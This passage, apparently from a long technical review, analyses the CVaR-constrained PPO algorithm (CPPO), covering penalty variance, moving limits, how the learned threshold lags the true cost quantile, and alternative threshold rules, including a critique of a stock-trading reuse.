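The factor 1/ε correctly compensates, on average, for the small share of episodes in the tail, but it makes the penalty vary widely from batch to batch. With ε = 0.05 and a threshold at the true quantile, 60 percent of ten-episode batches contain no tail episode, so their penalty term is zero. In the others, each tail episode's excess is multiplied by 20. Tangri and Calliess show that, under certain regularity conditions, the variance of a CVaR gradient estimate divided by the squared size of the gradient grows in proportion to 1/(εN).

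Spinning Up's default batch has 4,000 steps, with at most 1,000 per episode. A robot that never falls would produce only four episodes per batch, and 81 percent of such batches would contain no episode from the worst 5 percent.

### The same blame for every action

The penalty weight is the same for all actions in an episode. If a robot walks well for 900 steps, then stumbles and falls, the penalty discourages the 900 good steps as much as the stumble. PPO's reward term is more precise because each action has its own advantage.

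Penalizing every step in a tail episode equally does not bias the gradient. Good steps also occur in good episodes, so their random contributions cancel out over many episodes. But this takes a lot of data, and tail episodes are rare by definition.

A second value function could reduce the noise by predicting the final hinge penalty at each step. The update would then penalize each action only for how much it raised the prediction. As the previous section explained, this value function would need the episode's accumulated cost as an input, which CPPO's policy and value function do not receive.

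### Other ways to apply the penalty

The simplest fix is to subtract the penalty from the advantage of every action in the episode. The clipped objective then applies to both the advantage and the penalty, so the incentive to make a penalised action less likely ends once its probability has fallen by about a fifth. A larger penalty strengthens this incentive but does not change where it ends. Every action in the episode still receives the same penalty, regardless of how much it contributed to the outcome.

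The order of subtracting the penalties and rescaling the advantages matters. Suppose the ten episodes of the worked example are equally long and the advantages have a standard deviation of 1 that is unrelated to the penalties. Subtracting the penalties before rescaling raises the standard deviation to 10.4. Rescaling then shrinks the differences due to reward to about a tenth of their size and gives every action in the seven unpenalised episodes a bonus of about 0.5, however good or bad the action was. Subtracting the penalties after rescaling avoids both effects but leaves the problem of units.

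Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, rescale the two parts separately. Their algorithm limits the mean cost and has no threshold, so it is a contrast to CPPO and not a version of it. The advantage that enters the clipped objective is

rescaled reward advantage − λ · rescaled (cost advantage + disagreement penalty)

The disagreement penalty applies to actions for which several separately trained networks predict different future costs. Rescaling gives λ the same meaning whatever the units of reward and cost, but it also removes the size of the cost differences. A batch with trivial cost differences therefore has as much influence as a batch with disastrous ones, unless λ compensates.

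Another option is to cap the penalty. A cap prevents one extreme episode from dominating the update, but it also removes information that distinguishes CVaR from VaR. With a cap of 5 on the weights in the example, the episodes with costs 12 and 20 have the same weight, so reducing a cost from 20 to 12 doesn't lower the penalty. With a very low cap, the policy learns to exceed the threshold less often, but not by a smaller amount. Tangri and Calliess list a "CVaR clip ratio" in the settings for their CPPO reimplementation, set to 1,000 on one task and 300 on two others. This is presumably a cap, and it would seldom have an effect at such high values.

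An implementation can also subtract the penalty from the reward at the last step of the episode. The ordinary advantage estimates then spread the penalty over the episode's actions, with more weight on the later ones, and the value function learns to predict it. With Spinning Up's default settings, the direct effect of a final penalty on the advantage of an action 100 steps earlier is under 2 percent of the penalty's size. For actions before that, the effect depends on how well the value function predicts the penalty, and the penalty keeps changing as η and λ change.

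*Task-Oriented Cross-System Design for Timely and Accurate Modeling in the Metaverse* (2023) describes C-PPO, which optimizes the two terms separately instead of adding them. It raises the reward objective when the CVaR of the predicted cost is within the limit and lowers the cost objective when it is not. It needs no multiplier, but reward does not affect its updates while the constraint is violated.

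These differences make results for "CPPO" hard to compare. For example, Hou and colleagues also test a method called CPPO, but describe it as their own PPO with Monte Carlo weighting of the upper tail. They mention sorting episodes as a drawback of the Monte Carlo approach, which suggests that their version has no learned threshold.

### A limit that follows the policy

Ying and colleagues argue that a fixed limit is unreasonable because the policy improves during training. A walking robot's return may rise from almost nothing to several thousand. Early on, the policy could not meet a limit suited to the end of training, and λ would grow for a long time, while a limit suited to the start would soon have no effect. CPPO therefore sets the limit to the mean return of the K worst episodes of the previous round, with K/N larger than ε to reduce risk further.

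The choice of K determines what happens to λ when the policy stays the same. For the ten episodes with ε = 0.2, an ideal threshold and a step size of 0.1:

| K | Limit ℓ | CVaR minus limit | Change in λ per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | −4 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 13.33 | 2.67 | +0.27 |
| 5 | 10.2 | 5.8 | +0.58 |

With K = 3, the constraint requires the worst 20 percent of episodes to cost no more on average than the worst 30 percent did in the previous round. An unchanged policy cannot meet this constraint unless its worst episodes all cost the same. If the round above repeats with the same ten costs, the threshold reaches the flat stretch between 8 and 12 in the third round and stays there, while the multiplier keeps rising by 0.27 per round.

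Sampling noise can make λ fall after a lucky batch, but on average λ still drifts upwards. In any batch, F is at least the mean of the worst fraction ε, which is at least the mean of the K worst episodes. For an unchanged policy, the K worst episodes have the same expected mean in every batch.

λ stops rising only if the policy improves fast enough. In the example, the CVaR must fall by more than 2.67 in one round for λ to decrease. Suppose the three highest costs fall from 20, 12 and 8 to 14, 12 and 8. The CVaR is then 13, which meets the limit of 13.33, but the next limit is 11.33, which the same policy violates. λ may therefore stay low early in training, when returns improve quickly, and rise once progress slows.

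With a fixed limit of 13.33, λ would stop rising once the CVaR reached 13.33. A fixed limit also gives a standard for judging the finished policy, which the moving limit does not, because it depends on the policy's own recent results. The moving limit also loosens after a failure. If all costs rise by 10, the next limit rises by 10, and one round later the violation is back at 2.67.

The constraint thus works more like a growing preference for improving the worst episodes than like a safety limit. As λ grows, the objective J − λ · F gives relatively less weight to the average return. This is less harmful in CPPO because the cost is the negative return, so the policy still has to do its task well in its worst episodes. With a separate cost, such as collisions, an ever larger λ could lead a robot to avoid collisions by standing still.

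Ying and colleagues prove a lower bound on the return of the best policy under a fixed limit. If no episode can return more than M, and the best unconstrained policy has an expected return of J, the best constrained policy achieves at least M − (M − J)/ε. The bound is weak for small tails. For M = 3,500, J = 3,000 and ε = 0.05, it guarantees only −6,500. The bound also requires that some policy meets the limit. If the current policy already has the lowest possible CVaR, and its worst K episodes differ in cost, no policy can meet the next limit.

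Tangri and Calliess's reimplementation of CPPO uses fixed limits and adds a *proportional* term to the multiplier. This term raises the weight immediately, in proportion to the current violation, rather than only as λ builds up. They chose factors from 15 to 600 for this term, depending on the task. They tuned settings only for CPPO, because these factors have no established defaults. On the task where they chose 600, values of 1,200 and above destabilised training and caused the reward to collapse.

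Hou and colleagues cap their multiplier at 50. Their controller also keeps a running sum of past violations and stops adding to it while the multiplier is at the cap. Otherwise the sum would keep the multiplier high long after the policy had met the limit. A cap would bound the weight of the penalty in CPPO, but neither measure would make CPPO's moving limit reachable.

### Reuse for stock trading

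*FinRL-DeepSeek* (Benhenda, 2025) applies CPPO to trading Nasdaq-100 stocks. The agent trains on historical prices, and a large language model such as DeepSeek V3 reads financial news and gives each stock two ratings from 1 to 5, one as a recommendation and one for risk. The recommendation scales the agent's trades by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1. The risk ratings, weighted by each stock's share of the portfolio, give a similar factor that multiplies the episode's return D in the CVaR constraint.

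The printed objective adds the constraint term to PPO's clipped objective. Since training maximises the clipped objective, this would reward violations, so one of the two signs has to change. The paper also misdescribes the confidence level α, giving 0.05 for the worst 5 percent. The formula divides by 1 − α, so α = 0.05 makes the tail the worst 95 percent. For the ten example episodes, the CVaR would then be 6.4, close to the mean of 6.1, whereas the CVaR of the worst 5 percent is 20. The paper does not report the α, limit or learning rates that Benhenda used.

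The risk factor also adjusts gains in the wrong direction. A very high risk rating multiplies the return by 1.1, so a loss of 1,000 counts as 1,100, as intended, but a gain of 1,000 also counts as 1,100. A risky portfolio is therefore counted as safer whenever the episode is profitable, which is common when prices rise over the training period. Dividing gains by the factor and multiplying losses by it would fix this.

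Benhenda trained for 20 to 100 rounds of 20,000 steps each. With one step per trading day, the training period from 2013 through 2018 has about 1,500 steps. If each episode covers the whole period, a round contains about 13 episodes, and on average fewer than one falls in the worst 5 percent. All 13 would also replay the same price history and differ only in the policy's random choice of actions, so the tail would contain the agent's unluckiest choices rather than the worst market conditions.

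After 100 rounds, there is no evidence in the backtest that the constraint reduced losses. The CVaR of the trading returns was −0.0439 for CPPO and −0.0394 for ordinary PPO, so CPPO had larger losses in the tail. With the language model's ratings, the figures were −0.0437 and −0.0338. Reducing the ratings' influence on CPPO from 10 percent to 1 percent and then 0.1 percent changed the CVaR from −0.0437 to −0.0365 and then −0.0441. This irregular pattern looks like variation between training runs. The backtest CVaR also differs from the quantity CPPO constrains, because a backtest is a single episode and its CVaR can only come from shorter periods within it.

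The code became the starting point for a 2025 competition. FinRL Contest's *Task 1 FinRL-DeepSeek for Stock Trading* provides training scripts for PPO and CPPO, with and without the language model, and lists the average episode return, the KL divergence and the fraction of clipped updates as quantities to monitor during training. These don't show whether the threshold is far from the quantile or whether the multiplier keeps rising.

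## Whether the threshold follows the true quantile

CPPO adjusts the threshold η once per round using one batch, so η is a running estimate of a quantile that shifts with every policy update.

### Slow to fall, quick to rise

Let p be the share of episodes in a batch that cost at least η. In the printed listing, each round changes η by

−aλ · (1 − p/ε)

η does not move while λ is zero. Otherwise, the most it can fall in one round is aλ, which happens when no episode reaches η. If every episode reaches η, it rises by aλ(1/ε − 1), which is nine times as far when ε = 0.1.

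A batch with no episode above η always lowers η, even if η was correct or too low. In the earlier case of four-episode batches and ε = 0.05, this happens in 81 percent of rounds when η is at the quantile. In most other rounds, one episode lies above η and raises it by 4aλ. These moves cancel on average, so η hovers around the quantile as long as the policy stays the same.

During training, however, the quantile mostly falls, and η is slow to move in that direction. The cost in CPPO is the negative return, so costs fall as the policy improves. Suppose the returns of a walking robot's worst episodes rise by 3,000 over 750 rounds. The quantile then falls by 4 per round, and η can keep up only if aλ is above 4. The starting value of η also matters. If η starts at 0 and all returns soon become positive, η is above every cost and has to fall all the way to the quantile. Ying and colleagues do not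 report the starting value.

The paper's listing shows a plain gradient step for η. If Adam updates η as well as the policy, its rescaling largely cancels the factor λ, and η moves by at most roughly the learning rate each round. At a learning rate of 0.001, lowering η by 3,000 would take about three million rounds.

### A steady lag

A hypothetical example shows how large the lag can be with the plain gradient step. Suppose costs are uniform on an interval of width 100, with ε = 0.1 and aλ = 0.5. The quantile is then 10 below the top of the interval. If η is too high by e, the share of episodes with costs above it is 0.1 − e/100, and the expected change in η per round is −0.05e. If the policy doesn't change, each round therefore closes 5 percent of the gap on average, and the gap halves in about 14 rounds.

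Suppose the policy improves and the whole interval moves down by 0.25 per round. The gap e between η and the quantile grows until the correction of 0.05e equals 0.25, so the gap settles at 5. η then falls as fast as the quantile but stays 5 above it, and the penalty applies to only 5 percent of episodes instead of 10.

| Change in costs per round | η minus quantile | Share of episodes above η | F minus true CVaR |
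|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 10 | 0% | 5 |
| −0.25 | 5 | 5% | 1.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| +0.25 | −5 | 15% | 1.25 |
| +2 | −40 | 50% | 80 |

If costs fall faster than 0.5 per round, η cannot keep up. When they fall by 1 per round, η is about 100 above the quantile after 200 rounds. When costs rise, η can match their speed up to 4.5 per round, but at the higher speeds it stays far below the quantile.

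The share of penalised episodes settles at ε(1 − v/(aλ)) for any continuous cost distribution, uniform or not, that shifts down by v per round without changing shape. The size of the gap between η and the true quantile depends on that shape. If the tail is exponential and the episodes above the quantile exceed it by 50 on average, the same speeds give a gap of 35, again with 5 percent of episodes above η. For the penalty to apply to at least nine tenths of the intended share, aλ must be at least ten times v, so it must be at least 40 for the walking robot.

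With the shrinking step sizes that Chow and colleagues use, v/a goes to zero and the lag disappears. With fixed learning rates, the lag lasts as long as the policy keeps improving, and should fade once training levels off, provided λ stays above zero.

More threshold steps per round would also reduce the lag. C-PPO, the algorithm in *Task-Oriented Cross-System Design for Timely and Accurate Modeling in the Metaverse*, takes several gradient steps on the threshold before it checks the constraint. In the uniform example, ten steps per round would reduce the lag from 5 to about 0.6.

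### A small error in the CVaR, a larger one in the gradient

A wrong threshold affects the multiplier update, which uses the value of F, differently from the policy update, which uses its gradient.

The value is not very sensitive to η. F is flat at the quantile, so a small displacement e hardly changes it. If f is the probability density of the costs at the quantile, the overstatement is approximately

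(f/2ε) · e²

In the uniform example this is e²/20, so a lag of 5 makes the CVaR estimate only 1.25 too high. Tangri and Calliess likewise note that a threshold error affects the CVaR value only at second order.

The error in the policy gradient is proportional to e itself. A threshold that is too high by e removes the penalty from all episodes with costs between the quantile and η, and lowers the penalty of every episode above η by e. To first order, the gradient is off by e/ε times the gradient of the exceedance probability P(C > quantile). In the example, a policy change that lowers every cost by 1 also lowers the true CVaR by 1. At the lagging threshold, it lowers F by only half as much, because half of the tail lies below the threshold. For the same λ, the constraint therefore pushes the policy toward lower costs half as strongly as it would at the true quantile.

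A larger λ could make up for a push that is too weak, but the push can also be in the wrong direction. Suppose a robot's worst 5 percent of episodes are falls, the next 5 percent are collisions, and η lies between the two groups. A small change in behaviour reduces the loss from each fall and increases the loss from each collision by twice as much. The true CVaR increases because it averages over both groups. But F at the lagging threshold decreases because it excludes the collisions, so the policy update favours the change.

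The CVaR can never exceed F, which limits the harm from a lagging threshold. In the uniform example, with exact estimates and a fixed η, updates that lower F can still raise the CVaR, but by less than 1.25. A moderate lag therefore makes learning less efficient, but the CVaR cannot rise by a large amount while F falls.

### Thresholds far from the quantile

When η is above every cost, F equals η regardless of the policy, so the constraint does not affect the policy update. F then falls only as η does, by aλ per round.

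When η is below every cost, each episode has a penalty of C − η. The gradient of the constraint term is then λ/ε times the gradient of the average cost, so the worst episodes get no extra weight. In CPPO, this only adds weight to the average return, which ordinary PPO already maximises. F also becomes much larger than the true CVaR. For costs uniform between 0 and 100 and ε = 0.1, F is 500 at η = 0, while the true CVaR is 95.

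The threshold η approaches the true quantile faster from below than from above. With aλ = 0.5 and an unchanged policy, η takes 57 rounds to rise from 90 below the quantile to within 5 of it. From 90 above, it takes 174 rounds, because it falls by only 0.5 per round until it reaches the highest costs.

### What a growing multiplier does

Because λ multiplies the threshold's step, a growing λ acts like a rising learning rate for η. In the uniform example, a tenfold increase in λ cuts the lag from 5 to 0.5. But with ten episodes per batch and an unchanged policy, it also raises the standard deviation of η around the quantile from about 1.5 to about 5. If aλ exceeds 20, the expected correction is more than twice the gap between η and the quantile, so η swings from one side to the other. CPPO's moving limit tends to push λ upwards as progress slows, so η may lag early in training and fluctuate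 late.

A threshold that is too high can also make λ grow when the policy already satisfies the constraint. Suppose every episode's cost is below the limit ℓ, but η is 50 above ℓ. F then equals η, so the policy appears to violate the constraint and λ rises. With step sizes of 1 for η and 0.01 for λ, and λ starting at 0.5, η falls to about 1 above the limit after 15 rounds, while λ grows to 5. Meanwhile, the larger λ has no effect on the policy, because no episode is penalized. Once η drops below the highest costs, the penalties begin at ten times the original weight.

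This growth at least speeds up the correction, but when λ falls to zero, η stops moving and can become badly out of date. If costs then fall by 40, a threshold that stopped at the quantile of the uniform costs ends up 30 above every cost. If a tighter limit later raises λ to 0.01, η at first falls by 0.01 per round with a step size of 1, and it falls faster only as λ grows.

### Whole-number costs

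Many safety costs are counts, such as the number of collisions. In IcyLake, one of the tasks that Tangri and Calliess used, an agent crosses a small grid, and each visit to an icy tile adds 1 to the episode's cost. Without discounting, every episode cost is a whole number, so the share of episodes above η changes only when η passes a whole number.

Suppose 3 percent of episodes cost 6 or more, 1 percent cost 7 or more, and ε = 0.02. The quantile is 6. When η is just below 6, 3 percent of episodes exceed it, so η rises by aλ/2. When η is just above 6, only 1 percent do, so it falls by the same amount. No threshold near 6 is exceeded by exactly 2 percent of episodes, so with a fixed step size η moves back and forth across 6. This is mostly harmless because the episodes that keep entering and leaving the tail exceed η by very little.

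η swings more when costs are rare. If 99 percent of episodes cost 0 and ε is again 0.02, the true quantile is 0. CPPO counts ties as part of the tail, so at η = 0 every episode counts and η jumps up by 49aλ. Once η is above 0, only 1 percent of episodes count, so η falls by aλ/2 per round and takes 98 rounds to return to 0. If CPPO counted only costs strictly above η, η would still fall to just below 0 and jump from there.

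With aλ = 0.01, η jumps to 0.49 and the effect is small, but with aλ = 0.5, it jumps to 24.5. The penalty is then absent for the next 29 rounds if no episode has a cost above 10.

The second-order rule for the value of F also fails here. Tangri and Calliess assume that the cost value at the quantile has zero probability. With whole-number costs, it always has positive probability, and F usually has a corner there instead of a flat bottom. In the example with rare costs, F rises by 0.5 per unit as η increases from 0 to 1, so the overstatement is proportional to the error in η, not to its square.

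### Evidence from papers and code

No published plot appears to compare CPPO's threshold with the empirical quantile. All four figures in the CPPO paper show average reward, either during training or under changed body mass and disturbed observations. Ying and colleagues report no values for η, λ or the CVaR of the trained policies.

Reward alone is weak evidence about the threshold. The baseline PG-CMDP is a neural-network version of Chow and Ghavamzadeh's earlier method. It adds a learned threshold and multiplier to a plain policy gradient algorithm. Its average return was close to that of the plain policy gradient without a constraint: 929 against 897 on HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, and 597 against 629 on Walker2d, a two-legged walker. The standard deviations across the ten trained policies were between about 220 and 560.

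Very different thresholds could produce this result. If η was above every cost, there was no penalty. If it was below every cost, the expected gradient was the ordinary one multiplied by 1 + λ/ε, and Adam largely cancels such a factor. Or η may have been correct, and the changes that help the worst episodes may also help the average one.

The instructions for Benhenda's trading program do not fill the gap, because they do not list the threshold among the quantities to monitor.

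Within PPO, the methods most similar to CPPO's threshold update appear in two papers that optimise a quantile of the return, *Quantile-Based Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantile-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning using Two-Timescale Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023). Both run a quantile estimator alongside clipped policy steps. In the 2023 algorithm, the estimator has its own step size and no multiplier, so meeting a constraint cannot stop its updates. It also weights each recorded episode by the ratio of its probabilities under the new and old policies, which lets the estimate follow the policy between fresh batches. CPPO has neither feature, so success with these algorithms would be weak evidence about CPPO's threshold. Other methods avoid the problem by computing the quantile from each batch, including the CVaR-PPO baseline in *Return Capping* (2025) and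 the CVaR gradient in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026).

The most relevant test with drifting costs comes from outside reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues filtered answers from the language model Llama 3.2-3B by predicted toxicity in three settings, where the share of toxic candidates stayed stable, grew gradually or jumped. The realised CVaR stayed close to the target of 0.1 (with ε = 0.15) in all three. Their Rockafellar–Uryasev threshold rises and falls with the same asymmetry as CPPO's, but its updates omit the factor λ and its step size adapts to past gradients.

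They also prove a bound on the threshold's average value of F. For ε = 0.1, after 10,000 steps, this average exceeds that of the best fixed threshold by at most about 7 percent of the range of possible costs. The bound does not mean that the threshold follows a moving quantile, because even the best fixed threshold can be far from the current quantile. If the uniform costs from the earlier example fall by 0.25 per round for 1,000 rounds, the best fixed threshold for the whole period is 179 above every possible cost by the end.

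The main figures in that work also do not show whether the threshold in the CVaR formula follows the true quantile. They plot the realised CVaR and a different setting, which Chen and colleagues call the learned threshold. In one experiment this setting is the toxicity level above which the filter rejects an answer, and in a second it is the share of a portfolio in stocks.

### A measurement that would settle it

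CPPO already computes η, λ and the cost of every episode, so recording them is easy. Estimating the true quantile accurately is harder because it needs many episodes. In the uniform example, an estimate from ten training episodes has a standard error of about 10, which is too large to detect a lag of 5. With 1,000 episodes, the standard error is about 1.

An experimenter could pause learning every 50 rounds, run 1,000 fresh episodes with the current policy and plot the quantile of their costs next to η. The same episodes give the share of costs above η and the difference between F(η) and the minimum of F. This difference is the better measure when costs are whole numbers or when a range of thresholds is equally good. For a walking robot with episodes of 1,000 steps, each check takes a million steps, the same number as 250 of Spinning Up's default training batches. That is a lot of computation,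 but it is feasible in simulation.

We have to compare η with the true quantile in each round, because the average share of episodes above η can match its target over a whole run even when η is wrong most of the time. The net change in η is the sum of its updates, so with a constant λ, if η ends a period where it began, the average share of episodes above it over that period is exactly ε. In the example with rare costs, η is above the quantile in nearly every round, yet the average share is the intended 2 percent.

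A second set of training runs would show whether the tracking error matters. In these runs, the experimenter would set η to the quantile of a large fresh sample before every policy update and change nothing else. The test could use IcyLake, whose episodes take little compute, and a task with continuous costs. If both versions reach the same return and the same CVaR across many random seeds, the tracking error is harmless on those tasks. If the version with the measured quantile does better, the difference is the performance lost by learning η by gradient steps.

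## Other rules for setting the threshold

CPPO takes one gradient step on the threshold η per round and scales that step by the multiplier λ, so η can lag behind the quantile and stops moving when λ is zero. Other algorithms compute the threshold from the batch, give it its own step size, refit it to past costs, or keep it fixed while the policy trains. Several of them maximise the CVaR of the return without a constraint, but their threshold rules would also work with one.

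### The quantile of the batch

The most direct rule is to sort the costs in each batch. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, set η to the k-th highest cost among N episodes, where k is εN rounded up. Their estimate of the CVaR gradient is then

(1/(εN)) · sum over episodes of max(0, C − η) · ∇ log P(episode)

This is CPPO's penalty term without λ, evaluated at a threshold that exactly minimises F on the current batch. Sorting takes almost no compute, and the rule has no step size to tune.

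Averaging C · ∇ log P over the tail episodes without subtracting η gives a wrong gradient. The tail always contains a fraction ε of episodes, so the quantile has to move when a policy change makes tail episodes more likely, and subtracting η accounts for this. For example, adding 1,000 to every cost should leave the gradient unchanged, but without the subtraction it adds 1,000/ε times the gradient of the exceedance probability. Tamar and colleagues show that the error can be arbitrarily large.

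With the subtraction, the estimate converges to the true gradient as N grows, and its bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. Tamar and colleagues use this to prove convergence to a local optimum with a single learning rate, so the threshold doesn't need a separate timescale. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) collects more high-risk episodes but keeps the same bound, because it computes the quantile only from episodes drawn in the usual way. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) applies the estimator to the gap between the mean and the CVaR.

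### Bias in small batches

These guarantees apply to large batches, but PPO batches often contain few episodes. If εN is at most 1, the threshold is the highest cost in the batch, so no episode exceeds it and the penalty is zero. With ε = 0.05, this happens in every batch of up to 20 episodes.

Slightly larger batches make the penalty too weak. In the ten-episode example with ε = 0.2, the rule sets η = 12, so only the episode with cost 20 is penalized. If a policy change would lower every cost by the same small amount, the expected gradient for smooth cost distributions is (k − 1)/(εN) of its correct size, which is half for 20 episodes and ε = 0.1.

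When εN is a whole number, every threshold from the k-th to the (k + 1)-th highest cost minimises F on the batch. Setting the threshold to the lower end, the (k + 1)-th highest cost, makes the expected gradient for such a shift exactly right. In the example, this sets η = 8, so the episode with cost 12 is also penalised.

The estimated CVaR, which is the minimum of F, is also too low on average because the threshold is fitted to the same episodes that F is averaged over. For costs uniform between 0 and 100 with ε = 0.1, the true CVaR is 95, but the average estimate is 90.9 with ten episodes and 94.6 with 100. The multiplier would then allow a policy slightly over its limit. Taking the threshold from the previous batch makes the estimate too high instead, since F at a threshold chosen in advance is never below the CVaR on average. With ten episodes, the error would be about 3.5.

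The penalty also disappears when all the worst episodes have the same cost. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, by Luo and Delage, includes a maze in which each step has a cost of 1 and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. Early in training, many episodes never reach the goal, so their costs are nearly identical and none exceeds the threshold by much. The batch-quantile method, with 20 episodes per batch and ε = 0.1, never learned a reasonable policy. Losing the penalty would be less harmful in CPPO, because its main objective is the average return and the policy can still learn to reach the goal.

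### A quantile estimate with its own step size

A running estimate can combine information from many batches. Jiang, Hu and Peng use one in *Quantile-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning using Two-Timescale Policy Gradient Algorithms*. Written for costs, it changes η after each episode:

- if the episode costs at least η, η rises by b · (1 − ε)
- otherwise, η falls by b · ε

At the true quantile, these moves cancel on average. CPPO's rule makes the same moves, averaged over a batch, with b = aλ/ε. The separate recursion is therefore CPPO's update with λ held constant in the threshold step, so it doesn't stop when λ reaches zero or become erratic when λ grows. With a constant b, its threshold still lags while costs fall, as CPPO's does.

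The recursion converges to the quantile for a fixed policy under mild conditions on the step size. Jiang and colleagues also prove convergence and give rates when the policy learns on a slower timescale, and they give error bounds for the PPO version. The extra computation is negligible.

Their algorithms aim to maximise a quantile rather than limit a CVaR, so the basic version gives every tail episode the same weight, however bad it was. A CVaR version would use the hinge penalty instead. In simulated investment and inventory problems, their algorithms reached better quantiles than the baselines. These experiments tested the threshold and the policy update together, so they don't show how closely the threshold followed the quantile.

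### A threshold for single steps

Lee and colleagues use PPO as a black box. PPO first updates the policy with η and λ fixed. The algorithm then collects a rollout with the updated policy and uses it to take one gradient step on η and one on λ. Both updates therefore use data from the current policy, whereas CPPO updates λ with episodes from the previous policy.

Their threshold applies to the value of each time step, such as a robot's speed, and not to the total cost of an episode. With x for that value and c for the limit on its CVaR, PPO receives this reward at every step:

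r − λ · (η + (1/ε) · max(0, x − η) − c)

This avoids several of CPPO's difficulties. PPO handles the penalty through its advantages and clipping, like any other reward. Each step is penalised only for its own value, and the policy does not need the cost so far as an input.

A limit on single steps is a different constraint from a limit on the episode total. Suppose one robot breaks a speed rule in 5 percent of the steps of every episode, while another breaks it at every step in 5 percent of its episodes and never in the rest. If x is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, x has the same distribution for both robots, so they either both satisfy or both violate any limit on single steps. But with 1,000 steps per episode and ε = 0.05, the CVaR of the episode total is 50 for the first robot and 1,000 for the second.

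For their duality result, Lee and colleagues assume that the best threshold lies in some interval, and that for each threshold in this interval some policy satisfies the constraint strictly. Under this condition, searching over thresholds and multipliers solves the original problem exactly. With neural-network policies, a gap remains, proportional to the network's error in approximating an arbitrary policy. Nobody knows the interval in advance, so the algorithm starts from a reasonable guess. It also runs without the condition, but then solves the problem only approximately.

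The convergence theorem allows PPO's solutions to be inexact, as long as the resulting error in the gradients is bounded. The step size for η must become much smaller than the one for λ as the required accuracy increases. In the experiments, both step sizes were 5 · 10⁻⁵.

In four navigation tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, a simple robot had to avoid violations. The variable x was 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The tail fraction was 0.3, and the baseline was unconstrained PPO.

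| Task | Cost, PPO | Cost, Lee and colleagues | Reward, PPO | Reward, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

These are averages over each agent's last ten evaluation episodes. The method eliminated violations, but reward fell sharply in Button and rose in Push.

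Little can be learned about the threshold from these results, because the limit c was 0. A cost that is never negative has a CVaR of 0 only if it is always 0, so a limit of 0 on the mean would impose the same constraint. No policy can have a CVaR strictly below 0, so the duality condition fails in these four tasks. The multiplier could never decrease, because F is at least 0 at every threshold.

In HalfCheetah, Hopper, Swimmer and Walker2d, the speed limit was half the top speed that ordinary PPO reached. After training, Lee and colleagues compared η with the distribution of speeds over 100 episodes and found that it matched the quantile. This is the most direct published evidence that a Rockafellar–Uryasev threshold can reach the true quantile during PPO training.

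The comparison is evidence about the end of long, carefully tuned runs and does not show how far the threshold η lagged while the policy was improving. Lee and colleagues tried step sizes from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ and kept the one with which η and λ settled within 15 million steps. They also chose starting values from which η could reach its final value in that time. Their η update contains λ, which started at 0, so η could not move at first.

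### Refitting to all past costs

Chen and colleagues choose the next threshold by minimising the sum of two terms. The first is η + (1/ε) · max(0, C − η), summed over all past costs. The second is a quadratic penalty, or *regulariser*, for moving away from the middle of the cost range, which keeps the threshold stable at the start. The penalty's weight grows only with the square root of the number of costs, so the first term eventually dominates and η approaches the quantile of all past costs. The rule needs no hand-tuned learning rate, but it requires a known cost range and a record of past costs.

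The bound mentioned earlier, on how far the average of F exceeds that of the best fixed threshold, still holds when the policy changes. It applies to any sequence of bounded costs, including costs that react to earlier thresholds, as they do when a policy trains against η. The bound shrinks as 1/√T, where T is the number of costs, and Chen and colleagues prove that no online rule can improve on this rate for every possible sequence.

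Their guarantee that the realised CVaR meets its target does not apply to PPO, because it relies on a control setting that can force the cost to its minimum at once, such as a filter that rejects every answer from a language model. A gradient step on a policy cannot do this. A robot with a reliable emergency stop might come close, but then the limit would be enforced by the stop rather than by the training.

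In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues divided a portfolio between the S&P 500 and Treasury bonds from 1991 to 2025. The average CVaR of daily losses over rolling 180-day windows stayed close to the 1 percent target, though it rose modestly during the 2008 crisis and other periods of stress. This result reflects the combined system, including the controller's ability to sell all its stocks within a day.

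The rule's weakness for PPO is that it uses all past costs, most of which come from worse policies. Using only the last few batches would reduce this problem. If costs are uniform and fall by 0.25 per round, as in the previous section, with ten episodes per batch and ε = 0.1, the quantile of the last ten batches combined would lag by only about 1.1. Its standard error would be about 3, compared with 10 for a single batch. The guarantee would not cover this version, but it is easy to add to CPPO and has no step size that depends on the scale of the costs.

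### Training at a fixed threshold

With η fixed, F is an ordinary expected cost, and the algorithm does not need to track the quantile. One can train a policy for each of several thresholds under the constraint F(η) ≤ ℓ and keep the policy with the highest return. A badly chosen threshold lowers the return, but the policy still meets the CVaR limit if the estimate of F is accurate.

When costs cannot be negative, only thresholds from 0 to ℓ need to be searched. No threshold above ℓ can meet the limit, because F(η) is never below η. If costs are whole numbers, such as collision counts, some whole number always minimises F. A limit of ten collisions then requires at most eleven training runs, one for each threshold from 0 to 10.

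The search should cover a grid of η values rather than only follow improvements in the return, because the best return can fall and then rise again as η increases. In the earlier example with policies A and B, a search starting at η = 0 would find a worse return at η = 1 and might stop before reaching η = 4, where a grid search would find the better policy.

The main computational burden is the number of training runs, although they can run in parallel. To reach the best result at each threshold, the policy also needs the cost accumulated so far in the episode as an input. As Luo and Delage point out, the penalty on an episode's total arrives only at the end, which slows learning.

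Chen and Dang (2026), in *Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk–Reward Optimization*, avoid separate runs by optimising the threshold and a neural-network policy together over a large set of simulated scenarios. In their test problem, a retiree decides how much to withdraw each year and how to invest the rest. They prove that the best value on the sample converges to the true optimum as the network and the sample grow, even if the best policy is discontinuous. The learned decisions also closely matched those from a grid-based reference solution. However, the theorem applies to the best network for the sample, which gradient training may not find. The policy also cannot influence the market movements in the scenarios, whereas a robot's actions change the situations it meets.

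### Using more of each batch

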